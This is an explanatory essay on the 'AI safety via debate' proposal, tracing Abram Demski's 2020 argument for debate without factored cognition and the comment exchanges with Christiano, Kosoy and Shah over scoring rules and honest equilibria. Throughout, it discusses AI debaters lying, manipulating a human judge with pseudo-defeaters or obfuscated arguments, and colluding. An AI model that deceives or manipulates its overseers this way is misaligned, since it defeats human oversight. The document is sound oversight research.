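# Debate Minus Factored Cognition: Abram Demski's argument for AI safety via debate on different grounds

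## Debate and factored cognition before December 2020

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers humans cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, who picks a winner, and the verdict determines each system's reward. If the judge can recognise a lie once the other system points it out, lying should lose, and training should push both systems toward honest answers. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018, and work on it continues. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts from essentially the same game.

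The usual case for debate relies on the factored cognition hypothesis, which says that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into subquestions small enough for a human to handle. On 29 December 2020, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) defended debate without this hypothesis in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. His defence relies instead on the premise that someone can always show a human why a bad argument is bad. It developed from a complaint about judges that he had posted five months earlier on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research.

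### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two agents. Each agent sees a question and states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human reads the exchange and decides who won. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate.

Irving and colleagues' argument for debate depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated this as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hoped that both agents would tell the truth at equilibrium, the point at which neither can do better by changing strategy. Their rules let the two agents give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

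"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance. The result is encouraging, but it shows that honesty has an edge when neither agent can misreport the evidence. A human judge reading prose is in a much worse position, because the debaters can make false claims.

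### Splitting a question until a human can check it

Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, informally describes factored cognition as the idea that each question breaks down into easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original. The idealised version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answering a question can put subquestions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Each copy does only what a person could do in a short sitting, but the whole tree might answer very hard questions. Christiano had proposed a training method called amplification, meant to imitate such a tree, and he and his co-authors came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

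Adding up a list of numbers shows how debate and factored cognition connect. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers, and the list is 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9, 4. The true total is 39, but a dishonest debater says 41.

The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. These must add up to 41, because the judge can check the sum, so at least one of them must be false. The debater says 20 for the first half, which is right, and 21 for the second, which is wrong. The opponent disputes the second total, and the debater must split it again, say into 6 for the first pair and 15 for the last.

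| Numbers in dispute | Claimed total | True total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9, 4 | 41 | 39 |
| 5, 1, 9, 4 | 21 | 19 |
| 9, 4 | 15 | 13 |

After two splits, the dispute is down to a single pair. In the third step, the judge adds 9 and 4 and catches the lie, having done three additions where the full sum takes seven. The difference grows quickly with longer lists because doubling the list adds only one step, so a million numbers would need about twenty. An HCH tree would compute the same total by having copies add every pair and pass the results up. The debate follows only one branch of that tree, and the opponent chooses the branch most likely to contain an error.

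This is why Irving and colleagues likened debate to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE contains NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

A fast algorithm H can stand in for the human judge. If one AI system proposes an answer x to a question q and H checks it, the pair can solve problems in NP, where the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent can reply with y, the first system needs an x that survives every reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow in step with the size of the question, the class of solvable problems becomes PSPACE. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one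 can choose a fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. One of their examples is counting the primes below some enormous number. The debaters repeatedly halve the disputed range until the judge has to test only one number.

The likeness assumes a lot about the debaters and the judge. In the number game, suppose the first debater had honestly said 39. The opponent disputes the subtotal for one half anyway, and the debate ends with the judge confirming that 9 and 4 make 13. The judge has now checked only two of the eight numbers. To believe the total is 39, the judge must believe that the opponent could have found a false subtotal and would have pointed to it. So the debaters must already know the right answer to every part, be about equally strong, and have been trained to play well. The judge must get the small steps right and then accept large claims that nobody has refuted.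 In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski described this as a judge who is perfect apart from limited resources, and thought it would be strange for a human to trust the debaters in this way.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged limits to the analogy. They did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and they worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion.

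### Debates between people at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game with people in every role. Their February 2020 report, *Writeup*, describes debates over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but still mislead clever readers. One debater honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

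Free-text debate fell short of this, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on it. A dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or redirect the argument by answering with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still stood. The honest debater is supposed to win by focusing on the flawed step in the other side's argument, but in practice often could not keep the other side on that step.

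To address this, the team adapted the number game to debates in English, with rules that make the debaters zoom in. In each round, both debaters support their positions with a few short claims and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the debate.

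Arguments in English can exploit ambiguities that arithmetic doesn't have. In one debate, a debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" here could mean the ice with its air or the ice alone. Each step of the argument is defensible on one of these readings, but neither reading supports the whole argument, and the debater switched between them depending on which step was attacked.

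Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what came later, and may show the judge the answer. Either the copies answer consistently, which fixes the definition and makes one of the steps fail, or the judge can see that they contradict one another. Since human debaters can't be copied, the report suggests questioning a teammate who has left the room instead. The team found that cross-examination helped, but they did not yet have an answer to dishonest arguments so large that neither debater could find the flaw, a problem researchers later named obfuscated arguments.

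The judges were also told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so any debater caught lying should lose and any claim both sides accept counts as true. Barnes and colleagues admitted that the assumption could be false, but argued that this would not harm optimal play, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, the best strategy is honest, whatever the judge does when both sides lie. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect training, when both debaters may debate badly for a long time.

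### Demski's question about the judge

Demski had not seen that report when he wrote about much the same gap in *How should AI debate be judged?* (Demski, 2020), posted on 15 July 2020. He granted for the sake of argument that pointing out problems is easier than crafting misleading arguments, but he still could not see what the judge was supposed to do. A workable rule would have to make truthful play an equilibrium and also reward progress while the debaters were still far from it. A real person would also have to be able to follow the rule, whether the systems were poor or very good.

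Under the obvious rule, the judge votes for whichever answer now looks more likely, but debaters learn very little from this early in training. Suppose a clumsy debater claims that the eight numbers sum to 41 and gives 20 and 21 as the subtotals for the two halves. The judge has no reason to trust either subtotal, and no more reason to trust the opponent's objection, so splitting the sum barely affects the verdict and earns the debater nothing. Catching a lie does not help much either, because when both debaters are unreliable, an error by one is weak evidence that the other has the right total.

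Demski saw a different problem late in training. He pictured the first debater choosing the best answer, which leaves the second debater, who needs a different one, with a plausible lie. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater almost regardless of what follows, because objections probably come from the liar, and even a proven falsehood from the first debater might be a slip that doesn't affect the answer. The incentive that produced honesty therefore weakens once training has produced it. A suspicious judge does no better, because the transcript contains only unverified subtotals and one or two sums that the judge can check. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might work, but wanted to see the argument for one.

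Some of this depends on one debater choosing its answer before the other, and commenters suggested ways to fix that. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, proposed drawing new answers when the debaters agree, or rewarding them for differing early in training. Demski accepted that some version would probably work.

His other objection goes deeper, I think it is fair to say, than the order of speaking.

 

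One possible rule is that the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. In the number game, the liar lost because they gave subtotals for the two halves, but this rule doesn't require anyone to do that. A debater can answer 41 and say nothing more, and the judge, who cannot add eight numbers, cannot tell that the answer is false. An opponent who gives subtotals only makes more statements that can be attacked. Demski illustrated this with a short comic debate in which the silent debater wins. He also rejected the high-school debating rule that unrefuted claims stand, because it rewards whoever speaks last.

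Christiano answered the next day with a rule that depends on how much debate remains. With no time left, the judge makes a best guess. With N+1 steps left and no challenge from either side, the judge answers on the assumption that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of length N. In the number game, a judge can check the total of two numbers without help. With one round left, the judge can believe an unchallenged total for four numbers, because a challenge would have led to a pair the judge could check. With two rounds left, the same applies to eight numbers. Christiano also said that a debater who justifies a claim beats one who neither justifies nor challenges, so debaters no longer gain by staying silent.

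He conceded that the assumption would be false at the start of training. Even at the end of training, the judge would know only that neither debater expected to win such a challenge by much. He wrote that how much to infer from that was "basically the open research question".

Demski objected that the rule covered only debates without challenges, and Christiano referred him to the OpenAI report, where a disagreement over a subclaim starts a shorter debate that decides the whole debate. That cleared up part of the confusion, but Demski was still bothered that debaters need not give reasons that ever reach something a human can check. They could argue in a circle longer than the debate, or bury the flaw too deep for the debate to reach. The number game avoids this problem because splitting a list always produces shorter lists, but few interesting questions have that guarantee. Christiano thought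 a judge should simply stay uncertain about claims unresolved at the depth limit, and that this would make the judge uncertain about the original answer too.

### Debate without the hypothesis

The solution came from another commenter, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who was content for judges to state their honest opinion. Demski replied that debate was meant to handle justifications too large to explain to the human in full. Kosoy had not realised he was assuming this. Kosoy was somewhat sceptical of factored cognition and said debate could be useful without it, because an AI system that gives only answers it can fully explain to a person could still be superhuman by finding them faster than all of humanity could. In the complexity analogy, this is closer to NP than to PSPACE. Kosoy still worried that a sufficiently powerful system would manipulate people in strange ways, and hoped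 for a middle range of ability in which systems lie only in ways an opponent can expose.

Demski had heard that Christiano and Irving considered debate and factored cognition tightly connected, and he had not thought to separate them. He felt "a lot better" about Kosoy's version and explained in the same thread why it might work. Search can find convincing arguments that humans would have missed. The opponent guards against manipulation by searching for counterarguments, and the same guard applies to those counterarguments and the replies to them. Demski wrote that this would rule out manipulation under some assumptions about how well the guard works. None of it requires factored cognition or arguments bigger than a human can understand.

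Christiano replied that debate and HCH seem equivalent in the limit. People in an HCH tree with a few minutes each could easily work out how ideal debaters would play before a judge with the same amount of time, and that judge could decide a debate about what the tree would answer. In another comment, Demski wrote that all his concerns could be met by dropping the link to factored cognition and defending "a less ambitious thesis about debate". Christiano answered that he mostly cared about the ambitious thesis, but Demski's December post is about the less ambitious one.

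## The December 2020 argument: every bad argument can be shown to be bad

Demski needed a premise to replace factored cognition in his less ambitious thesis, and he found one in a discussion of terrible futures. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong had been worrying about AI systems that search for the option humans would rate highest. Even a system with a perfect model of a person would inherit that person's mistakes, so a wide enough search could find an option that looks wonderful but is terrible. This is a severe case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it.

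### From terrible worlds to bad arguments

In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) asked whether an option could be terrible in a way that nobody could explain to us. He used "hellworld" to mean a world of very low value by our own standards, perhaps one full of tortured simulated minds. Such a world might still look irresistibly good.

Armstrong at first thought that indescribable hellworlds must be possible. People can take in only a finite set of descriptions, and a much smaller set without their values changing. When a commenter questioned the second point, Armstrong asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture and keep the same values. A powerful AI system building a hellworld could presumably make the bad parts too complex to describe.

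He then supposed that a trustworthy AI system, one that always speaks in a way that increases our understanding, inspects the world for us. Even if it cannot describe the world, perhaps it can summarise what is wrong with it. Our values are vague and changeable, so calling any world bad requires some procedure for working out what those values are. The system could at least tell us which value the world violates and which part of the procedure produced that value. Armstrong thought it could always do this because our values come from us. He considered it "almost definitionally impossible" for a world to violate them in a way that nobody could ever summarise to us.

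It is hard to test this with examples. One commenter imagined a world like ours, except that animals and people unable to speak feel infinitely intense pain that leaves no outward sign. Armstrong pointed out that the commenter had just described it. The commenter then brought up Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and suggested that some worlds might be bad although no explanation can establish it. Armstrong replied that this was what he feared. He was also very sceptical of getting a trustworthy AI system, and thought that anyone who managed it would probably have solved the problem of safe AI.

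In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski considered the hypothesis that every bad argument can be shown to be bad, and judged it neither clearly true nor clearly false. If it is true, every terrible proposal has a defeater, his term for an explanation that shows the judge why something is bad. A human who could reliably get defeaters could then choose among an AI system's proposals without picking a disastrous one.

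Armstrong had assumed a trustworthy AI system that could supply defeaters. Without one, human trainers could teach a second system to object to whatever the first proposes. But they would reward objections that sound convincing, so the second system would also learn to produce clever objections to good proposals. The trainers have no independent way to tell a real defeater from a fake one.

Demski's solution was to extend the hypothesis from worlds to arguments. If an objection is bad, someone can explain why, and if that explanation is bad, someone can explain why, and so on at every level of the debate. He defended the extension by adapting Armstrong's reasoning, asking what it would even mean for an argument to be indescribably bad.

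That question is less persuasive when asked about arguments than about worlds. Armstrong could point out that our values come from us, but a mistake in a long calculation is a mistake whether or not any human could follow an explanation of it. Extending the idea from worlds to arguments is more plausible for manipulative arguments, which exploit some weakness in the listener, and Demski worried mainly about these.

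A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raised another difficulty. For a human to see that an argument is flawed, someone must be able to describe the flaw simply enough, and the human must also see that the description applies to the argument. Something like Armstrong's hypothesis supplies the description, but the commenter saw no reason to think the human would generally recognise that it applies.

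A judge can understand an objection without being able to tell that it is correct. Suppose a debater says that 5, 1, 9 and 4 add up to 21, and the opponent objects that the total is 19. A judge who can add only two numbers at a time understands the objection but can't check it. With factored cognition, the opponent could keep splitting the list until the judge could check a pair. Demski gave up the general assumption that such a split exists, so he needs defeaters that a judge can recognise as correct as well as understand, which is a good deal more than Armstrong's hypothesis provides.

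### The rules and the kitten

The next step was a game in which using a bad argument would be a losing strategy at any point in the debate. One AI system opens with a proposal, and the two systems then take turns. The debate stops at random, or when neither system has more to say.

After each turn, the judge decides whether the new contribution decisively defeats the previous argument, assuming nothing will defeat the contribution itself. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. The points accumulate, and the judge gives no separate verdict on the debate as a whole.

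Demski illustrated the rules with a person who has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it.

| Turn | Contribution | AI 1's total | AI 2's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 1 | Buy a kitten. | 0 | 0 |
| AI 2 | You may have to move, and the next flat may not allow pets. Bring donuts to work instead, and everyone will like you. | −2 | +1 |
| AI 1 | Your friend Sally would take the kitten. Your colleagues are health-conscious and would barely touch the donuts. | −1 | −1 |
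| AI 2 | I concede. | −1 | −1 |

The kitten proposal survives, but both systems finish below zero. AI 2 would have done better to accept the kitten at once and score 0. AI 1 isn't rewarded for making the better proposal, because its answer to the objection won back only one of the two points it had lost. The outcome also depends on when the debate randomly stops. If it had ended after the second turn, AI 2 would have kept its point and the human would presumably have bought donuts.

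Demski argued that these rules have an honest equilibrium, in which each player uses only honest arguments and concedes when it has none. A player who instead tries a fake defeater gains a point, but the opponent will expose the fake on the next turn unless the debate stops first. If the debate is likely enough to continue, conceding is better.

Scoring each turn separately also means that past losses don't change the value of the next move, so a player caught in one lie has no reason to defend it with another. If the debate is instead judged only once, at the end, a player who has lied can recover only by discrediting everything the honest player says, and will keep trying even if the chance of success is slim.

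### Why the penalty is two points

The penalty has to outweigh the chance of getting the last word. Let p be the probability that the debate stops immediately after a lie, and suppose that the opponent is certain to refute the lie if the debate continues. The liar gains 1 point straight away and then pays the penalty with probability 1 − p. If the penalty is 1 point, the expected score from lying is

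1 − (1 − p) = p.

This is above zero whenever the debate has any chance of stopping. Conceding earns exactly 0, so a player with nothing honest left to say should lie. If the penalty is 2 points, the expected score is

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative whenever p is below one half. With a 10% chance of stopping, a lie is worth +0.1 points under the smaller penalty and −0.8 under the larger one.

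The larger penalty can also deter lying when the opponent misses some lies. If the opponent refutes a fraction f of lies when it gets the chance, a lie earns 1 − 2(1 − p)f points on average. At p = 0.1, lying loses points on average if f is above about 56%. With a 1-point penalty, lying gains points on average even if the opponent refutes every lie it has the chance to. Against an opponent that reliable, any penalty above 1/(1 − p) is enough to make lying lose points on average, which at p = 0.1 is about 1.11.

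But honest players face the same penalty, because a dishonest reply can fool the judge. Suppose your opponent has just lied. You can concede and score 0, or try to refute the lie. Let r be the probability that your refutation convinces the judge, and s the probability that it convinces the judge but your opponent then overturns it with a dishonest reply. If we ignore anything after that reply, your average score from trying to refute the lie is r − 2s. This beats conceding only if r is more than twice s, which is Demski's informal condition for honesty to be the better strategy.

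For example, if r is 0.8 and s is 0.5, refuting the lie has an expected score of −0.2, so the honest player does better by letting it stand. With a 1-point penalty, the expected score would be +0.3. So the change that deters liars can also discourage honest players from refuting them.

Demski also considered an opponent who has just told the truth. Attacking that statement requires a lie, which the opponent can answer honestly. The attack is worthwhile only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as the honest answer. Taking both cases together, he thought the incentives somewhat favored honesty and could reinforce themselves. If lying is hard, few players try it, and honest players can refute lies without much fear of a dishonest reply. But if refuting lies is hard, few players attempt it, so others can lie freely.

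Demski called this "sketchy math" and acknowledged that some lies are much easier to tell than others. His condition gives a general argument for honesty only if the easiest lie is twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. That is a demanding requirement, and the premise about defeaters doesn't guarantee it. The premise ensures that a defeater exists, but not that it is easy to find or persuasive enough to survive a dishonest reply.

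### Kovařík's case for zero-sum scoring

Vojtěch Kovařík, another alignment researcher, argued in July 2020 that debate must be zero-sum, so that whatever one player gains the other loses. He and Demski had a similar picture of debate, in which each AI system protects the human from hidden flaws in what the other says. Demski noticed the resemblance only after he started writing *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, where he quoted Kovařík's argument.

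In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater does better to point out the flaw. But if the designers, hoping for clearer debates, make both sides lose when the judge is confused, the debater does better to stay silent, and the judge doesn't learn about the flaw.

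He expected the same trouble from any departure from fully adversarial scoring. If the players' total reward can vary, each must weigh exposing the other's flaws against protecting that total. He suggested imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and being wary of any rule that would give them a conflict of interest.

Demski agreed that penalising both sides for an unclear debate could discourage honest objections. His rules contain no such penalty, but he conceded that the broader worry applied to them outside the honest equilibrium. His premise guarantees that bad arguments have defeaters, but good arguments may still be vulnerable to pseudo-defeaters, which are dishonest replies that persuade the judge even though the argument they attack is sound.

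Demski argued that even if every argument has a pseudo-defeater, honesty is still an equilibrium, because an honest opponent will concede to a real defeater but answer a fake one. But when a debater doesn't know whether the opponent is honest, making a true argument may be no safer than lying.

The game then resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On their turn, each player can gain 1 point by making the opponent lose 2, so if each does this ten times, both finish at −10. Unlike in the usual version, the players move in turn and can resign at any time, so a player who doubts the other's honesty is better off resigning early. A bad proposal can then go unchallenged, as Kovařík feared.

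Early resignation is hard to interpret, too. Two honest players would also stop as soon as the rules allowed, having nothing to object to. A short debate might therefore mean that the opening proposal was good, or that the second player was deterred from attacking it. Short debates also give the systems little practice at answering dishonest objections, a skill they need if they are to stay honest.

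### Why Demski claimed only NP

Demski's judge makes mistakes, unlike the judge in the PSPACE analogy, who makes none when given enough information and uses further rounds to settle harder problems. In a reply under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski imagined a person using an AI system to find a short route through a list of cities. The person could easily check a proposed route's length by adding up the distances, but instead approves any route that the system describes with a word like "democratic" or "peaceful". With only an opening statement, this judge fails at a problem well within human ability. An opponent can point out that the claimed distance is wrong, and Demski assumed that people can correct such errors when someone explains them well enough.

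The objection returns the judge to a check that the judge could have done alone. The later rounds protect that check from manipulation but do not extend the range of problems the judge can settle. Demski wrote in the comments that debate's PSPACE capabilities "are eaten up by error correction". Debate keeps roughly the power of NP, meaning that the judge can recognise a good answer once someone has found it. This can still be very useful, because finding a good answer may take far more work than checking it.

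To get beyond NP, the judge would have to believe large claims merely because nobody had refuted them, and Demski had doubted since July that people should do this. He wanted the judge to weigh each claim on its merits. Under his scoring rule, the judge does assume that the latest contribution won't be defeated, which is fairly close to the trust he objected to. But that assumption decides the points for one turn, and the next speaker can overturn it. The judge doesn't have to accept the result of a computation too large for anyone to explain.

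Demski thought that if training reached the honest equilibrium, the arguments for PSPACE might also work for his game, and so might the link they support to HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves. He was unsure about those arguments and about whether HCH was the right standard for good answers. He argued that debate could have some justification even if those arguments failed.

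For harder problems, he suggested letting the judge consult debaters that had already been trained. The trainers would first use an unaided judge until they were confident that the debaters were honest. They would then freeze that version and train the next one, with the judge consulting the frozen version by starting smaller debates on particular points. This help could let the judge recognise more sophisticated defeaters, and the trainers could repeat the process. Demski noted that the procedure would need its own safety argument. If the first generation were not honest, its errors would enter the judgements used to train the second.

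### Training the debaters

Everything so far concerns how debaters should behave if they play well. Demski said he had not solved the problem of training them to play honestly, but he thought his rules might help. A statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next reply, so trainers can reward each statement before the debate ends. This is a form of myopic training, which encourages a system to deal with the present step without planning far ahead. Demski wanted debaters to respond honestly to the current argument rather than manoeuvre for later advantage. He acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much safety this kind of training provides.

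Demski saw another advantage to his rules if researchers could look inside a neural network and detect when it was lying, or even when it was reasoning about how to persuade people instead of about the question. They could penalise both players for this, because both are supposed to be honest. In ordinary debate, as he pictured it, the second player has to lie, and penalising it for that might stop training from making progress.

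Demski overstated the contrast, since Irving and colleagues had allowed both agents to give the same answer. He also described the advantage he claimed as fragile. If the rules require each player to offer a different answer before it can resign, a very good first answer forces the second player to defend something worse. He therefore preferred to let the second player resign immediately, even though the human would then see only one answer. He expected this to slow training only a little, because the second player would still have a reason to speak up whenever the first played badly.

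After a long exchange with Rohin Shah in the comments, Demski added a note to the post calling his own analysis of the game "pretty weird". He conceded that he had given little argument for preferring the +1/−2 rule to zero-sum scoring. He did not withdraw the premise that someone can always show a human why a bad argument is bad.

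## The comment discussion: what Demski and his critics conceded

Shah and Demski argued about scoring and other issues in the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Shah's first objection was that Demski had not avoided factored cognition, because Demski's premise about defeaters implied it.

### Whether factored cognition comes back in

Shah separated two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a person given any question can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers correctly. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree of subquestions that a person can check, but the person doesn't have to be able to find it. The person checks the answers at the bottom of the tree directly, and checks every other answer assuming the answers below it are right. The person must also never approve a wrong answer when the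 answers below it are correct.

Most people who can follow the proof that there are infinitely many primes would never have thought of it themselves. HCH and amplification need the strong version because a human does the splitting. In debate, the debaters look for the tree, so the weak version is enough, but debate has to assume that the AI systems are capable enough to find it.

Shah then tried to build such a tree out of Demski's defeaters. For the kitten proposal, it would look like this:

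| Subquestion | Answer | How the judge knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the best objection to buying a kitten? | You may have to move. | Takes it on trust |
| Does that defeat the proposal, if nothing answers it? | Yes | Checks it |
| What is the best reply to the point about moving? | Sally would take the kitten. | Takes it on trust |
| Does that defeat the point about moving? | Yes | Checks it |
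| What is the best reply to the point about Sally? | There is none. | Takes it on trust |

If AI 2 had found a flaw in the point about Sally, the tree would have continued downwards in the same way until someone conceded. Shah concluded that if debaters can find defeaters, Demski's premise implies weak factored cognition.

Demski objected to the answers that the judge takes on trust. A judge can see that an objection works, but would have to know how perfect debaters would play to know that no better one exists. Shah replied that these answers are true when the debaters play optimally, and wrote a special version of the hypothesis in which they automatically count as verified. Demski accepted that a judge with access to a debate system already in equilibrium would have something like this. But this is a large assumption to add, and Demski had hoped to avoid trusting a claim because nobody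 has a reply to it.

His other objection was that a correct answer may have no convincing argument behind it. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is the correct answer, but no tree of subquestions could establish it. An opponent could fairly say that the first debater has given no reason for answering "fish", and that objection has no defeater. Shah's construction works only if every objection to a correct answer has a defeater. Demski had assumed only that bad arguments have defeaters, which doesn't guarantee that true answers have good arguments.

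Shah replied that a "correct" answer could mean the answer we would want from AI systems if we knew everything they know. The best answer they could give about Plato's lunch is that nobody can tell, or a guess based on the usual Greek diet. Demski then replaced the Plato example with PSPACE problems. An HCH tree could supposedly count the primes below some enormous number, so that answer can be found. But in Demski's game, a debater defending the right count might lose because it couldn't give the judge enough reason to believe it.

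Shah then realised that he and Demski had been using different definitions. Shah had been treating an honest answer as one that a debater can justify with arguments that eventually have no defeaters. Demski agreed that such answers have trees, but this covers only questions whose answers a debater can explain convincingly to a person. These are roughly the NP-like questions he had claimed all along. He called the result "at best a highly weakened version of factored cognition". He then summarised the thread for later readers, reporting Shah's concession that his assumptions do not seem to imply the weak version. Shah accepted the summary but said he was still somewhat confused about how factored cognition related to the discussion.

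The weak version does matter in a stricter kind of debate. Shah pointed Demski to a derivation by Rafael Harth, who had just shown that it is the condition under which honesty succeeds in an idealised game. In Harth's game, the first debater gives an answer and a list of statements that together imply it. The opponent picks one statement. The first debater either explains that statement in the same way or ends the debate, in which case the judge tries to verify the statement. If the judge can't confidently verify it, the opponent wins.

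Harth proved that, with perfect players, a true answer can win exactly when someone can explain it in steps that always end in statements the judge can verify. The proof doesn't rule out a liar winning too. It also relies on an opponent who can only point at statements, whereas the opponent in Demski's game can argue back.

### The last word

Demski defended his unusual scoring by returning to the case where the judge gives only one verdict, at the end, and a losing debater keeps arguing. If that debater can always find a convincing dishonest reply, the verdict depends on who happens to speak last. Demski put the debater's chance of winning this way at about 50%, much better than conceding.

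Shah answered that a debater who keeps arguing doesn't necessarily win. Demski had assumed that an honest debater can refute every lie. If the liar runs out of convincing replies before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word. Both players can foresee this, so honesty is the best strategy and ordinary zero-sum scoring is enough. Even if the replies never ran out, Shah thought the first player could answer honestly while the second did whatever gave it a chance of winning, and people could still use the first player's answers.

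Demski conceded that zero-sum debate has an honest equilibrium, and that it has no dishonest one if every chain of replies ends with the honest player winning. But he thought the honest equilibrium was very weak if some chains don't end that way. Once the first player has told the truth, the second can agree and take a draw, or start a chain of lies that it wins half the time, and both options give the same average score. A debater that lies only when it would otherwise concede therefore does as well as an honest one, and does better once its opponents miss some lies.

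The rules partly determine whether the chains end. Shah had argued that an honest first player with a finite tree must win an unlimited debate, because each time the opponent disputes a claim, the debate moves one step closer to something the judge can check. Demski noticed that the opponent might refuse to dispute any particular claim. He imagined an honest debater who breaks 2 + 2 = 4 into smaller sums. The opponent replies that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the honest debater asks which of its steps is wrong, the opponent says it doesn't know, and that the flaw may lie deep in a huge argument.

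If the debate now turns to whether 2 + 3 is 6, the opponent can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on for as long as the debate lasts. Nobody would be fooled by this about 2 + 2, but if the judge doesn't understand the subject, the debate might never reach a step the judge can check.

Shah preferred rules that force each debater to attack the other's argument. Demski pointed out that the rules of Barnes and colleagues didn't guarantee this, because they let the malicious debater choose which objection to pursue when several are in dispute. Shah suggested following both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the resources, and Demski agreed that this would be easy to add. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano propose a different remedy for debaters who keep returning to the same question. Each time a debater chooses where the debate goes next, it must give up a little of its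 score.

None of this helps if the honest tree is itself too deep. Shah acknowledged that a debate of limited length needs a tree that fits within the limit, and that some questions presumably have no such tree.

Shah also pointed out that the +1/−2 rule, by deterring honest refutations, can let a lie in the opening move stand. If the first player lies and is more likely than not to have a convincing dishonest reply ready, the second does better to concede than to risk losing 2 points to gain 1. The liar then loses nothing, and the human is left with a false answer. With a 1-point penalty, a convincing refutation would at worst break even, so in this case the second player would object under the zero-sum rule but concede under Demski's.

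Demski replied, "You're right, that's really bad." He agreed that the chance of a dishonest reply would have to be below 50% in every case, which he called "a pretty high bar". Fear of yet another refutation could deter the first player from replying dishonestly, but only if the debaters were already fairly honest. When Shah asked why anyone could assume that, Demski said he had no reason to offer.

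Demski conceded less about collusion, which a commenter called the standard objection to non-zero-sum debate. He thought this objection relied on thinking of the training process too much like a person. If you train two systems on a prisoner's dilemma and reward each one only for its immediate payoff, they learn to defect, even though both would gain from cooperating. He accepted that other training methods might produce cooperation, and that a system that had developed its own aims might collude. He left that danger to more general safety techniques.

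### When every argument has a convincing reply

Shah's defence of zero-sum scoring depends on dishonest replies running out. Shah argued that if they never do, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

The debaters can observe only which statements convince the judge and which replies then change the judge's mind. Under Demski's premise, bad arguments are recognisable because they have defeaters. But if every sound argument also has a pseudo-defeater, every statement has a reply that beats it, and nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. For any honest equilibrium, there should then be an equivalent one in which the players sometimes lie. Shah suspected that with perfect players, either the second would concede after the first statement, or the two would keep refuting each other until the debate stopped.

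This is an informal argument about an extreme case, in which every honest argument has a convincing reply and the players are good enough to find it. Still, it shows that Demski needs more than his premise that bad arguments have defeaters. At least some good arguments must also have no convincing reply. Otherwise, Shah said, the designers need some way outside the debate to tell which arguments are good.

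Demski accepted that nothing distinguishes an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one "for sufficiently smart players". But he didn't want to assume that some arguments have no convincing reply. He had no strong reason to think people were immune to such replies, so he thought it more cautious to suppose that a search through all possible strings of text would find one for any argument. He had been relying on dishonest replies being harder to find than honest ones.

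That is a claim about training, which changes a neural network in small steps through gradient descent. Suppose the debaters have become mostly honest and are good at exposing lies. A small step toward lying produces a debater that lies badly and gets caught, so training pushes it back. To benefit from lying, the debater would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step". The debaters might therefore stay honest even though a skilled liar could beat them.

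Demski offered this as the best version of what he had been thinking, and said that spelling it out made him somewhat less confident in debate. He had been talking about an honest equilibrium without noticing that it requires that no misleading replies exist, while he was only prepared to assume that they are hard to find. He thought the same problem probably applied to ordinary debate. He also thought it would be difficult to gain confidence in the assumptions behind the argument about training.

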